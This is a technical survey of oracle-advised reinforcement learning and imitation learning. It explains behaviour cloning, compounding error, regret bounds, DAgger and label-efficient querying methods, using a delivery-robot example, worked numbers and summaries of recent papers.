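# Oracle-advised reinforcement learning: when access to good behaviour during training helps and when it does not

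## What an oracle is and what a learner may ask of it

In oracle-advised reinforcement learning, a decision-making program, called the learner, trains with help that it will not have once it is in use. The oracle is the source of that help, and can be a person, a hand-written program, a stronger model or a stored set of demonstrations. For example, a driving system may train on recordings of human drivers and then drive alone, and a language model may train on worked solutions and then be given new problems without them. How useful the help is depends on what the learner may ask of the oracle, whether the learner can do what the oracle does, and whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

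"Oracle-advised" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Most of the relevant work is called imitation learning or "learning from demonstration", a phrase that became popular after Schaal and Atkeson used it in 1997, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). Other terms name one kind of help. "Action advice" is a suggestion of what to do, as in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019). "Value advice", a term from *Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), is a number for how good an action is. The closest terms to "oracle-advised" are "oracle policies" in *Some Supervision Required* (2022) and "advised agents" in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Related work also uses the terms privileged information, policy advice, distillation and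 asking for help.

### The vocabulary, on one example

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The usual mathematical model, the finite-horizon Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward at each step. One run is called an episode, and its number of steps is the horizon, H.

Suppose that a delivery robot starts each morning at a depot and has two moves to get a parcel across a river, so H = 2. The depot is its first state, where its two actions are bridge and path. Each morning, the bridge is sound with probability 4/5. If it is sound, the robot crosses at once, delivers the parcel and earns a reward of 10. If it is broken, the robot falls into the river and earns nothing that day. The robot cannot tell from the depot whether the bridge is sound. The path earns nothing but leads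 to a second state, a gate. There the robot can push, which opens the gate and earns 9, or wait, which earns 0.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose a half-trained robot's policy picks the bridge or the path with equal probability at the depot, and pushes at the gate with probability 2/3. Its return, the total reward in one episode, is 10, 9 or 0. The value V of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy, so at the gate V = 2/3 × 9 = 6. The action value Q is the expected return after a particular action if the policy makes every later choice. For the bridge, Q = 0.8 × 10 = 8. For the path, Q = 6, the value of the gate. The depot's value is the average of the two, weighted by the policy's probabilities: V = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives the same definitions in general form.

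On these numbers, the bridge is the better action only while the robot sometimes fails to push at the gate. Once it pushes every time, Q for the path rises to 9 and the path becomes the better action. The value of an action therefore depends on who acts afterwards. This matters when the value comes from an oracle, because an estimate of 9 for the path is based on the oracle's own skill at the gate.

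### Why reward alone is often too little

A robot with only two moves to choose from can try both, but in longer tasks there are too many sequences of moves to try them all. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) illustrates this with a binary tree, in which H left-or-right decisions lead to 2^H possible outcomes, so thirty decisions lead to more than a billion. If only one outcome earns a reward, the learner has nothing to learn from until it finds that outcome. Li states the more general result that, with A actions per step, the number of samples needed can grow as A^H in the worst case, unless the environment has few states or the learner has few policies to choose between.

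Language models have the same difficulty when they train on hard problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in a mathematics collection when given 32 attempts at each. Common training methods score each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, it scores 31/32 and each failure scores −1/32, so the update pushes the model towards the success. If none succeeds, every score is zero and so is the update, however long the training runs. A stronger model would solve more of the collection, but its updates would still be zero on the problems it never solved.

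Trial and error can also do damage. The river in the example is a trap, a situation from which the learner can never regain a good return, and a robot that learns from reward alone discovers it by falling in. On physical machines, even harmless failures are expensive. *BEE* (2026) uses human corrections because it considers free exploration far too costly on real robots. Osa and colleagues also point to the danger to bystanders, which long kept powerful robot arms in fenced-off industrial settings.

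Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal argue in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that by following an oracle, a policy that already works, a learner can reach the oracle's level without exploring the whole environment. Their examples are modest: rules of thumb for spreading work across computers, human drivers, and PID controllers, which are simple feedback formulas that steer a machine back towards a target. People also use oracles because showing is often easier than programming, since an expert can demonstrate a task without knowing how to write it as code. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 driving network with only five hidden units, which learned from examples to map camera images to steering.

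### What the learner may ask

Recorded demonstrations are the most common form of help and the most limited, since the learner receives a fixed list of states and actions and can ask nothing further. Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of such a list, trains the learner to predict the recorded action from the state. Demonstrations are expensive to record. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of $290 per usable hour when a person steers the robot remotely. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), on a general model for robot manipulation, lists over 11,000 hours of demonstrations, some of them from simulation. At $290 per usable hour, recording 11,000 hours by remote steering would cost about $3.2 million.

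The demonstrator need not be human. In Wang and colleagues' system, a coding agent writes a program that performs the task in a physics simulator, and a video model turns the result into realistic footage. They estimate a one-time cost of about $9 per task plus $0.765 per demonstration, which makes the system cheaper than human steering from the sixth demonstration on. A robot policy trained on fifty of these demonstrations per task averaged 60.0% success on three real tasks, compared with 62.2% for one trained on fifty human demonstrations per task. The success rates are close, but three tasks on one robot are limited evidence.

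A more permissive arrangement lets the learner ask what to do in states it chooses, usually ones it has just reached. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts this with "cached" demonstrations, which show only the states the oracle visited. Answering the learner's questions requires the oracle to be available during training. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), the learner decides at each step whether to ask, and its use of the oracle is measured by the total number of questions. A learner can need more advice than a person is willing to give, which is partly why the Minecraft experiments of 2019 used a program instead of a human adviser.

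The learner may instead ask how good an action is. Li defines an "expert oracle" as a function that takes a state and an action and returns Q under the oracle's policy. This is more informative than a recommended action because it lets the learner distinguish minor mistakes from disastrous ones. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses a close variant, the advantage, which is Q minus V and measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. Few people can supply such values reliably, so they are usually computed. Daswani and colleagues took theirs from UCT, a planner that scores an action by simulating many continuations.

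A restart lets the learner begin an episode partway along the oracle's route, where the reward is nearer and the remaining search is shorter, but doesn't tell it what to do next. This is easy in a simulator that can be set to any state. Li distinguishes such simulators from weaker ones, which can return only to states the learner has already visited. Restarts are harder with physical bodies, and Swamy gives the example of a humanoid robot that someone would have to place in the middle of a backflip. With text there is almost no such difficulty. Qu and colleagues give the model a problem followed by the opening of a human-written solution, and instruct it to build on that opening.

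In a live takeover, the oracle acts in the learner's place. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes how a person watches a robot, takes control when its behaviour needs correction, steers it out of trouble, describes the correction and hands control back. The log also keeps the steps just before the takeover as evidence of what went wrong. Cheng and colleagues use a version without a watcher, in which the learner acts up to a randomly chosen step and the oracle finishes the episode. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) combined human takeovers with robots' own attempts across a fleet. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections on humanoids with dexterous hands as mixed in quality, because the operator's movements and the robot's do not line up at the moment of takeover. A mentor is an oracle that remains available while the learner acts for real.

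The last form of help concerns what the oracle knows, and the literature uses one word for two things. Qu and colleagues call human-written solutions "privileged" information, meaning access to good behaviour. *Variational oracle guiding for reinforcement learning*, by Han, Kozuno and colleagues, deals with facts that are available in training but hidden when the program has to decide. It compares this to a poker player who studies a replay with the opponents' cards face up. The difference determines what practice can achieve. A learner could in principle come to solve a mathematics problem unaided, because the problem contains everything that its solution rests on, but practice cannot reveal an opponent's hidden cards.

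In the narrower sense, privileged information means only facts that are available in training but not at deployment, and an oracle that acts on such facts is called a teacher. The same source of help can both show the learner what to do and draw on such facts. A worked solution demonstrates steps the learner could have taken, but it also reveals an answer the learner will not have later. The Minecraft adviser recommended actions and had perfect knowledge of the maze, while the learner had to cope with places that looked alike.

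| Form of access | What the learner receives | What it costs to provide | A real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | A fixed list of the oracle's states and actions | Operator time, about $2.42 per 30-second robot demonstration (Wang and colleagues) | Nine open datasets behind one robot model (*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*) |
| The oracle's action on request | One recommended action for a state that the learner chooses | An oracle on call, with a charge for every question | Finding the way through Minecraft mazes (*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*) |
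| The oracle's estimate of an action | A number, Q, for a state and an action | Heavy simulation, or a person's careful rating | Three Atari games (Daswani and colleagues) |
| Restarts | A starting point on the oracle's route | Little in a simulator or in text, a great deal with a physical body | Hard mathematics problems (Qu and colleagues) |
| Live takeover | Rescue, and a record of it | A person who watches throughout | 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, with 95% average success (*Learning While Deploying*) |
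| A teacher with privileged information | Guidance based on facts hidden from the learner | A simulator or a log that exposes the hidden facts | Poker replays with all hands visible (Han and colleagues) |

A learner can use any combination of these forms, and methods also differ in how they use the oracle's help. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) separates methods that fit the oracle's actions directly from methods that first learn a reward or value function and derive a policy from it. Some of these value-based methods use only a fixed dataset, while others also let the learner act in the environment without seeing rewards.

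### Three yardsticks

Judging whether an oracle helped requires a standard for the trained learner's return. The standard could be the oracle's own return, or the return of the best policy that the learner could carry out using only what it observes. The most demanding standard is the return of the best possible policy with access to every relevant fact.

In the delivery robot example, the oracle's policy, the best policy for the learner and the best possible policy all differ. Suppose the oracle is a porter who hears on the radio each morning whether the bridge is sound. The porter takes the bridge when it is sound and the path when it is not, but pushes the path's gate open only two times in three. The porter's expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A robot without a radio does best by always taking the path and always pushing the gate, for a return of 9. The best possible policy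 uses the radio and never fails at the gate, for an expected return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8.

Regret to the oracle is the oracle's expected return minus the learner's. The best robot without a radio has a regret of 9.2 − 9 = 0.2, which further training can't remove. A robot without a radio that copied the porter's mix of bridge and path, and the porter's failures at the gate, would earn only 7.6, a loss known as the imitation gap. A porter who has no radio and takes the path every day earns 6, so the best robot without a radio beats this weaker oracle by 3, and matching the porter would be a poor goal. Cheng and colleagues treat the return of a single oracle as the natural benchmark "to match or outperform", and a learner can outperform it when it also sees rewards.

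Whether the learner can match the oracle by copying it depends on realizability, the condition that the oracle's policy is among those the learner could adopt. In the example, the radio breaks this condition because no policy that sees only the depot can do what the porter does. Realizability can also fail when nothing is hidden from the learner. In Li's example, a neural network learns from human annotators, and there is no reason to expect that any setting of the network's parameters reproduces a person's judgement exactly. Theorists also use "realizability" for a different assumption, that the learner's set of policies contains an optimal one. Without that assumption, they call the setting agnostic and compare the learner with the best policy in the set.

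If this assumption holds, Li explains from earlier work, a learner that can act in the environment and ask for Q values needs a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Without it, Li sketches environments in which any method needs oracle questions or simulator samples in proportion to the number of candidates. For a million candidates, the natural logarithm is only about 14. In those environments, one candidate earns exactly as much as the oracle and differs from it only in states that the candidate never reaches. That difference is enough to make the oracle's answers nearly useless for finding the candidate.

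## Copying recorded demonstrations

Behaviour cloning only predicts recorded actions, so it needs neither a reward nor a simulator. However, the learner trains only on situations that the oracle reached, and must later act in situations that its own actions produce.

### The procedure

The data are n demonstrations, each a list of H pairs of a state s and the oracle's action a. The designer chooses a policy class Π, the set of policies that the learner could adopt, such as every setting of the weights of one neural network. Training then searches Π for the policy π with the smallest logarithmic loss, or log loss:

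loss(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all nH recorded pairs, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, 0.01 adds 4.6, and zero makes the loss infinite. In practice, a program adjusts the weights using small random batches of pairs and stops when the loss on held-out demonstrations no longer falls. Some versions instead count wrong actions, or use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions when actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces.

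Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on written answers is also behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The model's own tokens become part of the state it continues from, just as a robot's movements determine where it acts next.

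### How one mistake can spoil an episode

Supervised learning usually assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training examples. Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that imitation violates this assumption, because the learner's actions affect which states it meets later. A driving program trained on recordings of well-centred cars has no example of what to do at the edge of the road.

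To bound the learner's loss, suppose the oracle always takes the same action in a given state and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the return over H steps is at most H. On the oracle's states, the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the oracle would, so the chance of any mistake in H steps is at most εH. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where its error rate has no limit. In the worst case it earns nothing more, and so loses at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most εH × H = εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant, since the learner cannot lose more than the whole return.

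With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 points out of 100. This overstates the loss, because a first mistake at step 80 forfeits only the last 21 points. A learner that earns nothing from its first mistake onward loses about 5 points on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lost only the point for its own step. This growth of small errors into large losses is called compounding error, and it gets worse with episode length. At the same error rate, the learner would lose nearly 19 points in a 200-step episode. Concern about compounding error led to methods such as DAgger, which query the oracle about states that the learner has reached.

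### Why whole demonstrations give a better bound

The argument above takes ε as given, but ε depends on the number of demonstrations. By the standard analysis, n demonstrations reduce this per-step error to order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. If the return has range R, the regret is of order RH·log|Π|/n. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra prove that cloning with log loss has regret of order R·log|Π|/n, which is smaller by a factor of H.

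Their exact statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05, and a task that either succeeds or fails (so R = 1), the bound is about 140/n. About 1,400 demonstrations are therefore enough, with at least 95% probability, to bring the success rate within 0.1 of the oracle's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

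The extra H in the older bound comes from averaging errors over steps. An error rate of 0.001 over 100-step episodes can mean that one episode in ten contains a single mistake, or that one episode in a thousand is wrong at every step. If any mistake can lose all 100 of an episode's points, the average loss per episode is up to 10 points in the first case and at most 0.1 in the second. The older analysis uses only the average error rate, so its bound has to allow for the first case. But scattered mistakes are the easiest to detect from complete demonstrations.

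A simple version of the argument assumes that every candidate policy is deterministic and that one of them is the oracle's. If a candidate would depart from the oracle at some point in a fraction p of episodes, it agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate at least this bad agrees with all the demonstrations is at most |Π|·e^(−pn), which is small once p is somewhat larger than log|Π|/n. The policy that training selects therefore probably departs from the oracle in roughly log|Π|/n of episodes or fewer. Each such episode loses at most R in reward, and the others lose none. Longer episodes give a bad candidate more chances to err in use, but they also make the demonstrations more likely to rule it out.

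This count comes from episodes in which the oracle acts, whereas in deployment the learner acts. The difference does not matter if the oracle is deterministic, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting.

Log loss extends the argument to networks that output probabilities. The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole demonstration under the policy, apart from environment terms that are the same for every candidate. Minimising log loss therefore selects the policy under which the demonstrations are most likely. Minimising the number of wrong actions works equally well if every candidate is deterministic and training finds a policy with no errors. If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining error can reduce performance H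 times as much under that count as under log loss.

Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct. A learner that makes scattered mistakes at a rate of 0.001 can still lose 5 points in 100. The newer result is about how many demonstrations a learner needs before such mistakes become rare.

### What the result requires

The result assumes realizability, meaning that the oracle's own policy is in Π. It also matters whether the learner uses one policy for the whole episode or a separate one for each step. With ten states and two actions, a single deterministic policy requires ten binary choices, so log|Π| is about 7. Separate policies for 100 steps require a thousand choices, so log|Π| is about 693. The factor H then returns through log|Π|, because each demonstration supplies only one example for each step's policy. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites earlier work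 showing that, with separate policies and few enough states and actions to list, regret of order H²/n is the best possible. Most modern learners avoid this problem by using the same network weights at every step, as transformers do when they generate text.

Oracles that act at random are harder to copy. If an oracle takes the left road 60% of the time, a learner can estimate that frequency to within about five percentage points from a hundred demonstrations, but needs four hundred to halve the error. When one road is better than the other, the learner's regret also shrinks at this rate, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the roads are equally good, the error doesn't increase regret. Foster, Block and Misra's bound accounts for this with a variance term, which measures how much the oracle's random choices change its expected return and is zero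 for a deterministic oracle.

In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For separate policies, L is the logarithm of the number of candidates at each step. The entries omit constants and minor terms.

| Oracle and learner | Regret when the return has a fixed range | Regret when the return can grow to H |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic oracle, one shared policy | L/n | HL/n |
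| Deterministic oracle, separate policy at each step | HL/n | H²L/n |
| Random oracle, one shared policy | √(L/n) | H√(L/n) |

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that a learner that can question the oracle during training cannot, in general, do much better than one that only copies recorded demonstrations. There are environments with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has regret of at least a constant times H/n after n episodes. This holds even when a single wrong action loses the learner only one point.

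For example, suppose a robot starts each morning in one of two rooms and stays there all day. It starts in the rare room on one morning in n, on average, and the two candidate policies differ only in what they do there. After n mornings, there is a 37% chance that the robot has never been in the rare room. It must then guess which policy to follow, and a wrong guess loses H points on every future morning that starts in that room. Letting the robot ask questions doesn't help, because it cannot choose to visit the room.

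The theorem counts whole episodes, with the oracle answering at every step, so it leaves open whether a learner could succeed with fewer questions. It is also a worst-case result. The same paper constructs other environments in which interaction helps a great deal, and shows that interaction can help learners with a separate policy for each step.

### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction by varying the task length H from 50 to 500. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the program takes the screen image as input and selects one of nine actions. The oracles were trained neural networks that acted deterministically while being recorded, and each learner had the same architecture as its oracle but started from random weights. The researchers rescaled rewards so that the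 oracle averaged at most 1 at every length. Regret changed little on Walker2d as H increased. On BeamRider it fell slightly, possibly because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

In the text experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned from another to complete strings of three kinds of bracket, closing each in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string. This time, regret for a given number of demonstrations rose with H, the number of symbols to be written. The paper's explanation is that longer strings need a more complex policy and so a larger L. A measure based on the size of the oracle network's weights also rose with H, which fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. A horizon-free bound therefore does not guarantee horizon-free performance on tasks that get harder as they get longer.

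These experiments satisfied the theorem's main conditions by design. They support the claim that cloning copes with long episodes under those conditions, but do not show how often the conditions hold in practice.

### Learners that cannot match the oracle

Realizability often fails, for example when a small language model learns from a larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error can then depend on H again. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to whole episodes and is zero when those probabilities are equal. In their example, some policy in the class is within ε² of the oracle, but the policy chosen by minimizing log loss has an error of order ε²H, however many demonstrations there are. Minimizing log loss can also rule out a good policy because it gives zero probability to one recorded action, which makes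 the loss infinite.

Changing the loss can remove only part of the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues give a modified log loss that limits the amplification to roughly a factor of H if the learner can see the oracle's action probabilities as well as its actions. They prove that no loss that sums a separate term for each step can do better in general. A method that compares policies over whole episodes can keep the factor constant, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. For one simple family of sequence models, they show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor.

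Experiments since 2024 support the same conclusion. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers that saw only recent camera images to copy oracles that saw the full physical state. They varied H from 50 to 450 and divided the regret by the average error in predicting actions. This ratio grew strongly with H for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth when the learner could represent the oracle, so Song and colleagues suggest that errors compound more because of the mismatch between learner and oracle than because of a shortage of demonstrations.

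Sriraman, Liu and colleagues report a similar contrast for language models in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). Small transformers learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 fastest by cloning an accurate oracle of the same kind. On GSM-8K, a set of mathematics word problems, a model with 270 million parameters learned from one with a billion, and every method that trained on the learner's own answers did substantially better than cloning. The difference in size may not explain the whole gap, because the GSM-8K oracle also sampled its words at random.

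### When actions are continuous

The log-loss theorem relies on a measure that counts any two non-identical actions as completely different, even steering angles of 10.00 and 10.01 degrees. A learner can exactly match a deterministic choice among nine buttons, but from a finite set of examples it can only approximate a real number such as a steering angle. The result then depends on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies small deviations. If a deviation of 0.001 doubles at every step, it exceeds 1 after ten steps.

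Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can grow exponentially with H even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own oracle, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either oracle. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations makes one of the two systems unstable. Offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed dataset, has the same limitation. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

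Continuous actions do not always lead to the worst case. In Walker2d, for example, regret did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the oracle keeps the system stable and its demonstrations are spread widely enough over nearby states. They found that cloning with squared error accumulated large errors on a system built to be difficult. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and predicting four or eight actions at a time improved it further.

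Robotics researchers call this last technique action chunking. It seems to help because the policy predicts the oracle's actions from past states. A common explanation is instead that it leaves fewer decisions in which to go wrong, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found exactly the same reduction in compounding error with a policy that still chose one action at a time but based it on an older state.

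### Unstable results from stable training

Behaviour cloning can also be erratic when data are plentiful and the learner can represent the oracle. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained learners on 1,000 demonstrations of Walker2d, each 1,000 steps long, from a deterministic oracle. The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly, but the return swung widely, sometimes between one weight update and the next. The swings continued even with fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Block and colleagues traced them to the randomness of training on small batches, which changes each action very little but can completely change a long walk.

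This makes it hard to choose which version of a policy to deploy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still warns that a low loss on held-out data does not guarantee success at the task. How well held-out loss predicts success may depend on the choice of loss. In one Walker2d training run by Foster, Block and Misra, held-out log loss was closely related to the return, but under squared error some policies with nearly the same loss had very different returns.

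Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the swings in Block and colleagues' experiments, but made training much slower or more compute-intensive. The most effective remedy was to deploy a running average of the weights from recent updates, which steadied the return with almost no computational overhead. It also helped in their preliminary tests on language models.

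## Asking the oracle about the learner's own situations

If the oracle is still available during training, the learner can act on its own and ask what the oracle would have done in the states it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) turned this idea into DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which remains the standard method.

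### DAgger, round by round

DAgger's first round is behaviour cloning. In the second round, the learner chooses the actions that take effect, while the oracle labels each state the learner reaches with the action the oracle would have taken there. The designer adds these labelled states to the earlier data and retrains the learner on all of it. Later rounds repeat this with the newest policy, and at the end the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

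When a driving program drifts to the edge of the road, the oracle labels the correct action there. On-policy distillation applies the same scheme to language models, with a stronger model labelling text the learner wrote.

Early policies can be so poor that the learner gains little from their episodes. DAgger can therefore let the oracle act at some randomly chosen steps, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. In Ross and colleagues' experiments with the video game Super Mario Bros., where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, halving this probability each round took Mario slightly further, an average of 3,030 per stage compared with 2,980 when the oracle acted only in the first round. The oracle's actions probably helped because early policies often left Mario stuck in one place, producing the same state over and over.

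The same experiments showed why more demonstrations do not always help. The Mario oracle, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to clear an obstacle from right beside it. The cloned Mario got stuck there however much data it had. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a human oracle, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the cloned driver's falls from the track, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off.

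Those learners were simple linear models. Park, Rasyad and colleagues (*DreamVLA*, 2026) ran a similar comparison with a large vision-language-action model, which turned camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated humanoid robot. After each failed attempt, they reset the simulation to a random moment in that attempt and let the oracle, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, finish the task from there. They added only successful recoveries to the training data. Both learners in the table trained on 800 recordings, but one had 200 demonstrations and 600 recoveries, collected over three rounds.

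| Task | Oracle's success | 800 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations and 600 recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 88.6% | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 74% | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 81% | 57% | 69% |
| Walk, then pick up an object | 76% | 0% | 18% |

Each learner's figure comes from 100 trials, so the six-point difference on the drawer could be chance, but the difference on picking is too large to be chance. Whether a grasp succeeds depends on small position errors, which a clean demonstration never contains.

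### The guarantee

The theory behind DAgger comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing the cases it will be scored on. A method is no-regret if its average loss, over many rounds, approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss for a round is how often the policy's action differs from the oracle's in the states that policy reached.

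If some policy in the learner's class disagrees with the oracle on only 1% of the states in the pool, a no-regret learner's average loss approaches 1% or less. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, so it disagrees with the oracle on about 1% or less of the states that it reaches itself, which are the states it will meet in use. Retraining on the pooled data is a no-regret method if the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem can guide expectations for such learners but does not guarantee the result.

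A low rate of disagreement is only useful if each disagreement is cheap. Recoverability, written μ, is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the oracle takes over straight afterwards:

μ = max [Q(s, oracle's action) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q is the action value under the oracle's policy, and the maximum is over all states s, actions a and steps of the episode. A small μ means the oracle can easily recover from any single mistake.

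To see how μ affects the guarantee, suppose the learner acts for the first t of H steps and the oracle acts for the rest. The return is the oracle's when t = 0 and the learner's when t = H. Raising t by one transfers one decision from the oracle to the learner, in a state the learner reached. This doesn't change the return if the two agree there, and lowers it by at most μ if they differ. Over H steps, the regret is therefore at most μHε, where ε is the rate at which they disagree in states the learner reaches.

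For example, a road might have H = 100 steps, each earning one point. If a wrong turn wastes one step and the oracle can then carry on as before, μ is 1, and a learner with an error rate of 0.001 loses at most 0.1 points. If the road runs along a cliff, a wrong turn on the first step loses all 100 points, so μ is 100. The bound for the same error rate is then 10 points, equal to the older bound for cloning.

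*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds DAgger's regret at order μH·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of episodes the oracle labels. With a million candidates and 1,000 episodes, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 1.4 points on the ordinary road and 138 points on the cliff. The cliff figure is more than the learner can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

Cloning with log loss has a bound of about 1.4 points on both roads, because the bound depends on the range of the return and not on μ. When data is counted in episodes, DAgger's guarantee is therefore no better than cloning's on the easy road and much worse on the cliff. The weak guarantee on the cliff is partly due to the analysis, since Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove that a variant of DAgger matches cloning's bound without any assumption about recoverability.

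### Counting labels instead of episodes

An episode is an odd unit of cost when the oracle is a person who has to label every step of it. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy for a whole episode, picks one state from it at random, asks the oracle for the right action there and updates the policy at once. With B candidate policies and N labels, its regret is of order

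μH·log(B)/N

A recorded demonstration contains H labelled states, so N labels make up only N/H demonstrations. Cloning's log-loss bound is therefore RH·log(B)/N, where R is the range of the return. This is R/μ times STAGGER's bound. On the ordinary road, with a million candidates and 10,000 labels, STAGGER's bound is about 0.14 points and cloning's is about 14.

Answering a question usually takes more effort than recording one more step of a demonstration. If it takes C times as much, the same total effort yields C times as many recorded labels as answers, so STAGGER has the better guarantee only when C is far below R/μ. On the road, R/μ is 100, so a question could take ten times as much effort as a recorded label and asking would still give the better guarantee. Asking has no advantage in these bounds on the cliff, where R/μ is 1.

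This is consistent with the earlier result that questions cannot, in general, do much better than recordings, because that result counts whole episodes rather than individual labels. For the robot that spends each day in one room, a hundred labels from the same day all give the same answer, and STAGGER asks for only one of them. More generally, a learner that updates after every label can use each answer before asking the next question.

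STAGGER saves labels, but it runs a full episode for each one, and the bound does not count episodes. Ten thousand labels take ten thousand episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but very hard to run on a real robot. Li and Zhang assume that acting in the environment uses no resources.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with episodes of 1,000 steps and trained networks as oracles. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the two easier tasks. For Walker2D, they suggest that asking the oracle would still be worthwhile if a question cost three times as much as a recorded label. The theorem covers discrete actions and these bodies have continuous ones, so the experiments support the idea of asking about single states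 but don't test the theorem.

Asking about every state in an episode worked much less well on Ant and HalfCheetah, and often did worse than cloning. Early in training, the policy soon goes wrong, but the oracle still has to label the rest of the episode. The difference was smaller on Hopper and Walker2D because those episodes stop when the body falls.

### Starting from recorded demonstrations

STAGGER starts with no information about how to act, so it wastes questions, and the learner may never get far enough to ask useful ones. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any recorded demonstration, then runs STAGGER on the rest. In practice, this means cloning the demonstrations first and questioning the oracle afterwards. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two that the demonstrations and the oracle's answers would each support alone,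 although the cloning part can be weaker by a factor of up to H.

Li and Zhang also construct a task in which the mixture does far better than either source alone. An oracle drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the car slides onto a safe slope, where the correct action returns it to the edge and a wrong action leads to a rest area. A driver who knows the way out of the rest area can rejoin the road, but one who doesn't is stuck there until the episode ends.

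The oracle never makes a mistake on the slope, so no recording shows the way out of the rest area. A cloned driver must therefore learn the right action for nearly every state on the slope, which the oracle rarely visits. STAGGER's early policies go over the cliff before they have seen much of the edge. A learner that has demonstrations and can also question the oracle needs only a few demonstrations to cover the edge. It learns the way out by asking once in the rest area, and mistakes on the slope are then harmless.

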